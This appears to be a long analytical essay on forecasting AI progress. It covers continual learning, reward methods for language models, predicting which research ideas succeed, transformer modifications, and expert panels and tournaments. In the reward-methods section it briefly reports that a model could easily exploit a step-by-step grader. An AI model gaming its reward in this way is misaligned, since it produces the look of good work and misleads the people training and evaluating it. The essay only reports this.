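Only Patel and Kokotajlo gave odds for the same milestone. Patel described it in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) and proposed a test for it. After six months, an AI video editor should understand the channel, its audience and Patel's preferences as deeply as a human editor would.

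#### Can a model judge its own work?

Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips. The models did these jobs passably but didn't get better at them. A model could learn Patel's style from corrections during a session, but had lost it by the next session.

Patel considered one possible solution, in which a model takes vague feedback, invents practice problems with checkable answers, and trains itself on them. "This just sounds really hard," Patel wrote, and there was "no obvious way" to fit continuous learning into current models. This doubt is mainly about the second of the four steps, since feedback like "make it punchier" doesn't include a way to score the result.

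Ryan Greenblatt, who expected AI to transform the world at a similar date, thought the gap was smaller. In Greenblatt's view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. Current models learn less from each example than people do, and they are worse at judging their own results in a way that stays reliable when they are trained on those judgments. Greenblatt saw both as differences of degree and said that models were improving at both. If so, continual learning may arrive through ordinary progress, and a forecaster could in principle measure the trend, whereas Patel's view implies that it needs an invention, which leaves no trend to extend.

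Patel (2025) later offered some indirect evidence in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, pointing to the many companies building exercises that teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Patel argued that most of this training would be pointless if a model that learned like a person were close. But a laboratory that expects such a model in two years can still profit from one that uses Excel next month, so its spending is weak evidence of its forecast.

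#### Can it learn without forgetting?

Google's Titans design, from December 2024, keeps the main model frozen and adds a small memory network that changes its own weights when something surprising happens. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, divides the network into fast layers that update immediately and slow layers that hold steady. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. It had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests did not measure whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted that the method would be enough.

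Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less" and was not a breakthrough. Liu says that a system with human-level learning would also have to gather training data from its own experience and work out what problem it is trying to solve. Existing methods rely on people to supply tidy data.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, citing the continual backprop algorithm. He has a stake in the answer, having co-founded a company to build agents that learn from their own experience. Sutton and Liu could both be right, because curing forgetting would complete only part of the third step and none of the second.

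#### How fast will the work go?

Kokotajlo replied to Patel that once AI could write software better than any human, AI research would speed up enough for innovations that "feel intuitively like they might come in 2032" to arrive later in 2028. He did not claim that the problem was easier.

Patel's date was seven years away in June 2025, so roughly five and a half years of progress at the June 2025 pace remain. At double that pace, it would take until the autumn of 2029. Finishing by the end of 2028 would require slightly more than two and a half times that pace, starting now. METR has estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks is about twice as fast as a year ago, which makes Kokotajlo's forecast more plausible than it looked in 2025. But learning a job from vague feedback is far from a well-scoped task, so the same speedup may not apply.

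Kokotajlo still expects rapid progress. In a November 2026 debate summarised in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20%. Patel's earlier forecast of 2032 for AI that can learn a job is hard to reconcile with Patel's current expectation that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030.

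Karpathy's ten-year estimate covered not only continual learning but everything else that keeps agents from working like employees, including weak computer use and a lack of general intelligence. He has also said that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning, which could take much less than ten years.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in mid-2025 that the company had "some evidence" that the problem was easier than it seemed, but he did not describe the evidence. Amodei and Douglas may have known of unpublished results, as OpenAI's researchers did about reasoning models in 2023. An optimistic executive might also have said the same thing without such results.

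#### Do the weights have to change at all?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls continual learning a distraction that appeals to researchers' taste for hard puzzles. Lambert expects larger models with more context to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz made a similar point about Patel's essay-writing example. If a few corrected paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save good examples and load them at the start of every session.

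Lambert and Mowshowitz defend the text route, which skips most of the third step. A model with fixed weights can't forget its old skills, although it can fail to find the right note.

### What safety researchers expect

A small 2026 survey asked AI safety researchers about continual learning and published the answers of nine. It defined an effective continual learner as an agent that updates persistently during deployment, learns new capabilities efficiently and doesn't catastrophically forget old ones. Of the seven who estimated the chance of widespread continual learners within three years, five gave less than 50%, and three of those five gave less than 30%. One respondent expected this to take 10 to 15 years. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

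Some of that spread may come from the wording of the definition, because people who read it strictly were forecasting a harder event than people who didn't. Two respondents complained that it seemed to require changes to the weights and so excluded a model that writes skill files for itself. Another thought it was too loose to forecast.

One respondent gave widespread continual learners a 40% chance but would have given working prototypes about 65%. Dividing 40 by 65 gives about a 62% chance of wide deployment if a working prototype exists. This respondent named cost, reliability and security as possible obstacles. Another thought laboratories were already holding back because they couldn't control what users would teach a model.

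That concern is partly justified. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, says that widely deployed continual learners may arrive soon, but that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, fixed model. If a model keeps learning after a company tests it, the company has not tested the version in use. The 70% chance of release in the made-up chain may therefore be too high for the routes that change the weights, and too low for the one that only adds text.

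The survey is weak evidence of what experts in general believe. Its organisers described it as low-effort, and the named respondents included graduate students and research fellows but nobody from a company that builds leading models. Even if the seven had been a random sample, the share of such researchers who would answer below 50% could be anywhere from about 30% to 96%. The disagreement is more informative than the majority view, because people who think about this subject for a living gave answers so far apart that an average would mostly hide how much they differ.

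### What had shipped by December 2026

Under a loose definition, continual learning was already on sale. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) announced a feature called continual learning that helps factory-vision software from the German company MVTec adapt to changes in production. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the old ones and without keeping all the old data. They cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. These narrow systems do one kind of prediction and are not what people mean when they ask when AI will learn on the job. But a forecasting question worded only as "continual learning in commercial use" would have resolved yes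 by June.

General-purpose models have several substitutes for learning on the job. Chatbots save facts about a user in a separate database and look them up later. Coding agents write notes to files and read them at the start of the next session. Long notes on a recurring task can become a skill file, a set of instructions that the model loads only when it needs them. Some models can process one or two million tokens of text at once.

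Customers can also change a model's behaviour by training a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen ones. Google offers this for its Gemini models. It works for modest adjustments, but a person has to collect the examples and start the training, so the model isn't learning from its own work.

No leading company appears to have released a general-purpose model that keeps updating its own weights as it works. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, treats such a model as still to come. Engram, a start-up mentioned in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that the model knows a company the way a long-serving employee does. This aim is not evidence that the method works.

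Research had moved closer to learning on the job in November, when Jiajun Fan and colleagues presented a 27-billion-parameter language model that can adjust its own weights. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may one day cite the paper as a turning point. In the test, the model had to repair a damaged version of itself, and larger models did this better. But restoring a lost ability is easier to check than gaining a new one at work, because the repaired model can be compared with the undamaged one.

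#### Whether notes count

Patel compares relying on saved notes to teaching the saxophone to a line of students who each get one attempt and then write advice for the next. No amount of advice will let a beginner play well on the first try. Patel saw a milder version of this problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After summarising a long session to save space, it would undo an improvement that had taken real effort, because the summary left out the reason for it.

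The policy writer Dean Ball had the opposite experience in February 2026. While working on a new project, Claude Opus 4.6 looked through Ball's earlier projects, found a data problem from two months before, and planned around it. A human engineer would gain that kind of knowledge over weeks on the job. Ball concluded that the gap might close without any breakthrough.

Both accounts are anecdotes, and they are compatible. A sentence is enough to describe a data problem but not good timing on a saxophone. Notes should therefore count as learning on the job if the question is whether a model improves with experience at work that people can largely put into words, such as software. They should not count if the question covers "any white-collar work", as Patel's does, unless somebody shows that notes are enough for the parts that are hard to describe. As with neuralese, a forecaster has to decide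 what counts before the number means anything. A forecaster could avoid the argument about weights by asking how much better an agent does its hundredth job for a customer than its first, and comparing that with a new employee's improvement.

### Was Douglas right?

Douglas's forecast has less than four weeks left, but under Patel's definition it has already failed, because the video editor test takes six months and a product would have had to be available by the end of June to pass it this year. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". This is ambiguous evidence about learning, since the model might simply be bad at editing video, but it shows that the milestone remains unmet.

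The forecast also looks wrong if the definition requires a widely available model to update its own weights, unless such a model is released this month. Unpublished success inside Anthropic would change that only if "solved" referred to research, not products.

Douglas's prediction arguably came true if notes, skill files and long context count as learning on the job. These tools are clearly useful, and Ball and others found them better than expected. But chatbots already had saved notes and long context when Douglas made the prediction in December 2025. If those had been a satisfying solution, there would have been nothing left to solve in 2026, so Douglas must have expected either something new or a large improvement. The evidence that the tools improved enough is mostly users' impressions. Mowshowitz's forecast deserves a better grade because Mowshowitz named the text-based approach in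 advance and claimed only that it would be good enough.

Douglas's full sentence also included "probably". If that meant 70%, the Brier score is 0.09 for a hit and 0.49 for a miss. Which score applies depends on what Douglas would have counted as a hit, which Douglas didn't specify.

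## Predicting which research ideas will work, including new reward methods

Anyone forecasting continual learning has to guess whether researchers will find a way to grade ordinary work that no program can check. Language models have had three main reward methods so far. Shortly before the latest became widely used, the best-known public evidence favoured a different method.

### Three ways to grade a model

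The oldest of the three methods rewards answers that people like. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which one a rater would choose, and its score serves as the reward. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated the method in 2017 by teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easier to recognise than to define. They argued that it would help with goals nobody could write down as a formula. That was a reason to expect the method to be useful, but they didn't predict when it would be. It became standard five years later, with InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

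Step grading rewards each line of reasoning. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* described a grader trained on 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in mathematical solutions. When choosing among many attempts at a problem, it picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a grader trained only on final answers. OpenAI suggested that step grading could be more effective and safer if the result held outside mathematics, but gave no date or probability. In 2022, a DeepMind team had found a smaller advantage on school mathematics problems. Step grading led to sounder reasoning, but grading only the final answers produced about as many correct answers with less labelling.

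The third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards a model for results that a program can check, such as a correct number or code that passes its tests. It became established with OpenAI's o1, and four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a working method with its R1 model. R1's reasoning training rewarded correct answers and a required format. DeepSeek had also tried grading each reasoning step, but found that steps were hard to define and hard to judge automatically, and that the model could easily exploit the grader.

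A forecaster in the summer of 2023 could reasonably have bet on step grading, because OpenAI had just published a strong result for it. The results from RLSlow, OpenAI's internal reasoning project, were still secret. The State of AI Report's nine technical predictions include several about reinforcement learning, but none about step grading or checkable answers for language models. Closed laboratories don't publish their full methods, so step grading may still be part of their training.

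### What might replace checkable answers

Raschka says that GPT-6 Astra still learns from checkable rewards and that any language model likely will "in the foreseeable future", but the forecast has no date, so nobody can score it.

*AI 2027* gives a date of March 2027 for its fictional company to find a more efficient way to learn from solutions that took a lot of computing power to produce. The method is called iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means using far more computing power on a problem than usual, for example by running many copies of a model and letting each think for longer. Distillation means training a new model to reach the same answer with less computing power. The company then amplifies the new model and repeats the process. The scenario also extends this method to work that no program can check, by having a model use a lot of computing power to judge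 subjective qualities and then using its judgments as training data.

The idea is much older than the scenario. OpenAI first tested it on five toy tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a graph. The model had to learn a direct solution from small deductions, such as joining two short paths into a longer one. The experiment used no human judgments, so it provides little evidence about whether the method can grade an essay or a business plan.

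The scenario's deadline, the end of March, is still almost four months away. In a loose sense the forecast was already true when it was made, since reinforcement learning already lets a model make many long attempts and trains it on the successful ones. *AI 2027* describes a jump in efficiency but doesn't state its size or probability. A company could make such an advance without telling anyone, so people may not agree on whether the forecast came true by the deadline.

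### Can experts pick the better idea?

These three reward methods all succeeded to some degree, so they can't show how often a promising idea fails. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test that included the failures. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and described them without their results. The task was to predict which method had done better on more benchmarks, out of at least three. Both methods in a pair had results in the same paper, which made the comparison fairer.

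Twenty-five researchers judged 45 pairs in their own areas of language research. Five people judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%. Using only the most accurate researcher on each topic would have raised this to 60.0%, but nobody could have known in advance who that would be.

The automated system combined GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 other pairs, with a tool that found and summarised earlier papers. It was right on 29 of the same 45 pairs, or 64.4%. Its lead over the experts is only seven pairs, so luck could account for much of it. The system scored 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs, but this can't be compared with the experts' score because Wen and colleagues had picked a difficult subset for the experts.

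Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, and other leading models, including o3, did about as well. Wen and colleagues call this no better than random guessing, which slightly understates the models' accuracy. Each model judged every pair of ideas twice, in opposite orders, and contradictory answers counted as wrong, so guessing each answer at random would score 25%. GPT-4.1's accuracy on single answers was therefore between 52%, if it never contradicted itself, and about 76%, if all its misses were contradictions, because one of the two answers in each contradiction is correct.

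The trained system may have learned to spot features that winning ideas tend to share. To test this, the researchers had a language model suggest possible features, such as more advanced mathematics, and examined 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when the winner had more of the feature, and 69% when it didn't. Such features probably helped, but they can't explain most of the system's success.

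Finally, the researchers tested the system on new ideas for prompting language models that had never appeared online. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. The system predicted whether each idea beat an existing method, and it was right on 21 of 33, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If most of the new ideas failed, always predicting that the existing method would win would score above 50%, so 50% may be too low a baseline.

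#### A small model trained on leaderboards

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, drew 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards instead of tables from single papers, and compared each pair on one benchmark. They trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, which scored 77.1% on the test pairs, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. Contradictory answers again counted as wrong. The small model's accuracy was about 85% when the gap between the two ideas was large and 71% when it was small.

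Its advantage disappeared outside language research. On 705 pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. A differently trained version scored 49.1% on the same pairs and 67.5% on the pairs that Wen's team collected.

The main leaderboard test also gave the model some hindsight, because the ideas for training and testing came from the same years. The model could learn which kinds of method were winning at the time, while a real forecaster has to predict next year's winners from this year's. One version of the model justified some choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Favoring newer ideas works fairly well on a leaderboard, where scores usually rise over time, but it can't help a laboratory choose between two proposals from the same week.

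### What the newest models can predict

By late 2026, the leading models could do much of this without special training, at least on small problems. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to predict how 269 changes would affect programs for tasks such as estimating taxi fares. Each model saw the current program, its score and the exact change to the code. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (an R² of 0.49). GPT-6 Astra got the direction right for 76%.

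Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2. But this comparison groups changes by their actual results, which a forecaster doesn't know in advance. Any imperfect forecaster will look too cautious about the ideas that turned out best, because part of their success was unpredictable.

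Someone deciding what to run needs the reverse slope, which predicts the result from the forecast. For Opus 5.5, this is R² divided by the published slope of 0.61, or about 0.8. When it predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. The slopes for the other four models are between 0.6 and 0.75. Because all five slopes are below 1, users should shrink these forecasts.

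Even a moderately accurate forecast can save a lot of computing. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had a language model rank an agent's candidate solutions before the agent ran them. The agent then needed about 15 hours to match what it had previously achieved in 24.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared how well models and human experts choose a series of experiments. A model or an expert proposed each experiment, and the same coding agent carried it out. Opus 5.5 attempted seven research tasks and refused an eighth. On those seven, it matched the best expert attempt with less than half the computing time, though the saving could be anywhere from 1.15-fold to 4.4-fold. This shows skill at learning from results as well as predicting them.

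A separate part of the study tested prediction alone, on 1,173 experiments. Repeating the previous experiment's score gave an average error of 0.61, relative to the typical change between experiments. Random variation between training runs made an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models' error was roughly halfway between these two figures. On Jaffe and Sherburn's trend line, the best models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

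None of this involved predicting a major invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final solutions, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' solutions had none either, so the tasks may not have required one. Good results on this test are therefore weak evidence that a model, or an expert, could have recognised the transformer in 2017.

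The tasks also had a clear score, which much real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, but the result is consistent with the worry that skill on checkable problems carries over only partly to other work.

#### Models forecasting their own experiments

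In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read recent papers, proposed 415 follow-up experiments and gave each one a probability of passing a threshold the models had set themselves. A separate agent then tried to run all of them, including those the models had ranked last. The forecasts were better than a base rate, but not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the original paper and the proposals, so hours of reading and searching had added little. The experiments the models ranked highest were also not clearly better than the ones they had written down first.

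Whether a proposal passed depended heavily on the threshold it set. For one paper, four agents proposed to test whether a model's own errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. Reviewers thought all four results supported the idea, but only three passed. Those three agents had required a difference of 5 percentage points, while the fourth had required 8. A forecaster who gave the idea itself a 90% chance of being right could have scored badly on the fourth question.

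### How many transformer changes survive?

If experts struggle to judge single ideas, it makes sense to start with a base rate. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one codebase and trained them under the same conditions, with about 223 million parameters in the standard model. Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve performance. Six of the inventors answered a request to check the code, and all confirmed it was correct.

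Most of the changes that helped were small, needed more parameters or computation, or came from the codebase used for the test. Several are now standard. Open models such as Llama and Qwen use RMSNorm, a simpler way of keeping the numbers inside the network in a steady range, and SwiGLU, a change to the second calculation in each block. DeepSeek-V3 and many other large models use mixture of experts, which splits that second calculation among many sub-networks and runs only a few of them for each token.

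Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes at 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the baseline three times to measure how much scores vary by chance, because 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 62% chance of producing at least one false success. After correcting for this, they found two clear improvements. One of them, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts, leaving one clear improvement out of 19.

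That 5% survival rate is based on a very strict standard. Seven changes had looked promising at the smaller size, though most not clearly enough to count, and all seven beat the baseline at 3 billion parameters. The smallest gain was more than four times the usual variation between runs at 1.2 billion. Counting all seven would give a survival rate of 37%, although three share an ingredient and all seven were compared with the same single baseline run. Zhao and colleagues put the equivalent figure for the 2021 study at about five in 40, or 12%.

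Replacements for attention have a worse record. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. Researchers have proposed dozens of versions that need less, but Gwern, a writer who keeps a bibliography of them, concluded in mid-2023 that none had replaced the standard transformer in more than a few niches.

Some of those ideas have since succeeded in part. Most layers of Google's Gemma 3 attend only to nearby tokens, and DeepSeek-V3.2 selects a limited number of earlier tokens to attend to. Qwen3-Next uses a recurrent mechanism that needs less computation in three-quarters of its layers and standard attention in the rest. Anyone who predicted in 2020 that efficient attention would reach major models was right, but it has not yet replaced standard attention. Mixed designs like these could also make a public wager on the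 transformer harder to settle.

The chance that a particular proposal will succeed can be much lower than the chance that at least one proposal of its kind will. If each of 40 proposals independently had a 10% chance of being widely adopted, there would be about a 98.5% chance that at least one would be. A forecaster can therefore be almost certain that leading models will have a different design in three years and still give any particular new paper's proposal a low probability of wide adoption.

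### Why small experiments mislead

Researchers can't test every idea at full size, so they rely on small models, but the ranking of ideas can change as models grow. In a 2025 comparison, a looped design called Mixture-of-Recursions lost to an ordinary transformer at 135 million parameters but often won at larger sizes. Raschka notes that its advantage was clearest with smaller training budgets, and that several of the designs performed almost equally well at the largest budget.

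The looped model did better partly because it could train on more text with the same amount of computation. A small component sets how many times each token passes through the loop, and tokens that leave early save computation. The extra text helps less when every model has already trained on a great deal, so a test with a short training run can overstate the benefit of this kind of design.

Depth can cause a different failure. HybridNorm lets the variation in a network's internal numbers grow from layer to layer. This growth was manageable over the smaller model's 24 layers but too large over the larger model's 28. Rankings among the successful changes also shifted. The best change at 1.2 billion parameters, a modified form of attention called Softpick, came sixth at 3 billion, and a combination that had been seventh came first.

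The usual measure of success, how well a design predicts the next token, can also miss weaknesses in the design. Researchers often use it because it takes little compute and changes smoothly. One replacement for standard attention was only 2.4% worse than the baseline by this measure, but its average accuracy on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning was 16 percentage points lower.

Even watching the start of the real training run doesn't always help. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed forecasters the first fifth of 682 runs and asked them to predict the rest. On a scale where 0 is as accurate as repeating the last value and 1 is a perfect forecast, the best language model scored 0.66 on the smooth curves of ordinary training but 0.43 on the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning. No method reliably identified the runs that would later fail. Knowledge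 of how training works helped in one experiment, where a change to the code took effect only after the first fifth. Two models read descriptions of the changes and ranked all 36 pairs of runs correctly, while picking the run that was ahead at that point was right only 46% of the time.

A made-up example shows how much a good small-scale result should count. Suppose 10% of proposed designs would help in a frontier model, and a small test gives a positive result for 80% of those and 15% of the others. Out of 1,000 proposals, 80 useful ones and 135 useless ones would pass, so a design that passes has a 37% chance of being useful. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality would raise that to 76%. But two tests at a similar size are rarely independent, because both would miss a problem that appears only in larger models.

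A failed small test is not conclusive either. Narang and colleagues tried especially hard to make the Universal Transformer, an early looped design, work, and tested 25 configurations of it. None matched the ordinary transformer, and a forecaster relying on that result in 2021 would have given looping a very low chance of success. The only two configurations that did better than the first attempt cut the number of loops from 16 to two, the number Nanbeige and GLM-5.4 use today.

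## Pooling opinions: expert panels, markets and a wager on the transformer

Two forecasters could have drawn opposite conclusions about looping from that 2021 test. Averaging their estimates limits the error if either is badly wrong, and many published percentages about AI are averages of some kind. How much averaging improves accuracy depends on how the estimates are combined and whether the forecasters tend to make the same mistakes.

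### Three ways to combine estimates

Suppose five people estimate the chance that a leading company will release a model with a new architecture next year at 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 20%, and the mean is 37%. Converting each probability to log-odds, averaging those and converting back gives 31%.

If the most sceptical of the five says 0.1% instead of 5%, the median stays at 20% and the mean slips to 36%, but the log-odds average falls to 17%, because the step from 5% to 0.1% is large on the log-odds scale. This sensitivity is useful if the sceptic has a strong reason for the lower number, and harmful if they picked it carelessly. A single answer of 0% would pull the log-odds average to 0%.

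All three methods give a result between the lowest and highest answers, which can be too cautious. If two people both start at 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%, someone who knew both pieces would multiply the odds (7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1) and say 84%. If the two people had read the same article, 70% would still be right. The best way to pool therefore depends on how much of their information people share, and surveys rarely measure that.

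### Errors that a bigger panel keeps

Each person's error has a part that is their own and a part that everyone on the panel shares. If the parts are independent of each other, then for a panel of n people

typical error of the average = √(shared² + own² ÷ n)

If forecasters have individual errors of typically 20 percentage points and share an error of 10, one forecaster is off by about 22 points and the average of 25 by about 11. The average of a million would still be off by 10. Disagreement within a panel reflects only the individual errors, so close agreement doesn't show that the shared error is small.

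Shared errors often come from shared arguments, such as the one about hard tasks that Epoch AI found behind the low forecasts for Cybench. The organisers can also introduce an error in the question, which averaging cannot remove because every respondent reads it. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked respondents what share of American work hours would involve generative AI by 2030, and told them the current figure was 2%. A newer version of the study behind that figure put it at about 4%.

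### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Its forecasts of catastrophe have not yet resolved, but it also included many short-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

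| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

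Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the people with the better general forecasting record did worse. But all four results depended on the pace of language models, so they are closer to one failure than to four separate ones.

Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as the experts, who were each judged on their own subject. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

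The climate questions help to explain how the experts could do better on AI but not overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 320,000 and the experts' was 600,000. The experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their advantage on AI may therefore come partly from a general optimism about their own subjects, although there are too few questions to be sure.

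#### Medians and simple rules

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. The gain is large for a method that requires no extra knowledge, and it suggests that much of the error was particular to individual forecasters.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was perhaps slightly better than assuming no change, but it didn't beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that both formulas do well on rare events that never happen and quantities that move slowly, which many of the questions concerned. On the AI benchmarks, assuming no change would have been a terrible forecast. The result supports starting from a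 trend more than it supports ignoring experts.

The participants had some skill. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, equivalent to the 3rd percentile. But accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with estimates of existential risk, so readers can't use the resolved questions to decide whose long-term forecasts to believe. A question due in 2030 may be more informative about AI. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.

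### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament collected its forecasts in a single year. In June 2025 the same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys people every month and sometimes repeats a question to see whether they have changed their minds. It recruited 339 experts: computer scientists, economists, AI industry workers and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

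For quantities such as a benchmark score, panelists give a central estimate and usually a range, with what they think is a 25% chance that the true value falls below it and a 25% chance that it falls above. They also explain their reasons in writing. Murphy and colleagues usually report the median expert's answer, but they use the mean when a question divides 100% among several scenarios, because the medians might not add up to 100%.

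About half of the variation in the forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. The different kinds of expert gave similar answers, and the superforecasters mostly agreed with them but expected slightly less progress. This is useful to know because many people assume that economists are sceptics and industry staff are enthusiasts. But all the groups read the same news, so their agreement is not evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

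#### The 23% that was not a probability

The panel's most quoted early result concerned three descriptions of AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. The survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, but the report originally presented these figures as the probabilities experts gave to the scenarios themselves.

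The two can differ a lot. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% otherwise. The share they should expect on average is 27.5% (0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 10), but the most likely share is 10%. The scoring rule determines which of these they should enter, and neither is their 25% probability of rapid progress.

After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its report in December 2025 to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended asking the question this way because people may never agree on which scenario came true, whereas a vote of the panel produces a result that can be scored. This is a fair reason, but at least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question by mistake, and others probably did too. The corrected sentence may therefore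 not describe what people answered, even though it matches what the survey asked.

Critics also objected that panelists had no option below the "slow" scenario, in which AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. The institute replied that it had asked panelists to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and agreed to make this clearer when presenting the results.

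#### What later surveys found

Results soon passed the panel's forecasts of benchmark scores. In the first survey, in summer 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 75% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the harder fourth tier.

In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years ahead of the median forecast, but the set contained only 15 problems, so the panel's forecasts for 2026 and 2030 were only about three problems apart. A reader's comment noted that the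 previous best four models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which none of those models had solved.

The eighth survey, in April and May 2026, asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured in human working time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the starting point at the survey's launch as 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. These groups differ widely in knowledge, yet all three medians were roughly double the starting point, so the shared figure may again have influenced the answers. Before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

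These errors are all underestimates, partly because underestimates can be confirmed before a forecast's deadline. A score can overtake a 2030 forecast in 2026. But if the panel was too hopeful in expecting driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, nobody can confirm that for another four years. A list of forecasts that resolved early will therefore always make a panel look too cautious. The questions with deadlines at the end of 2026 will give a fairer test.

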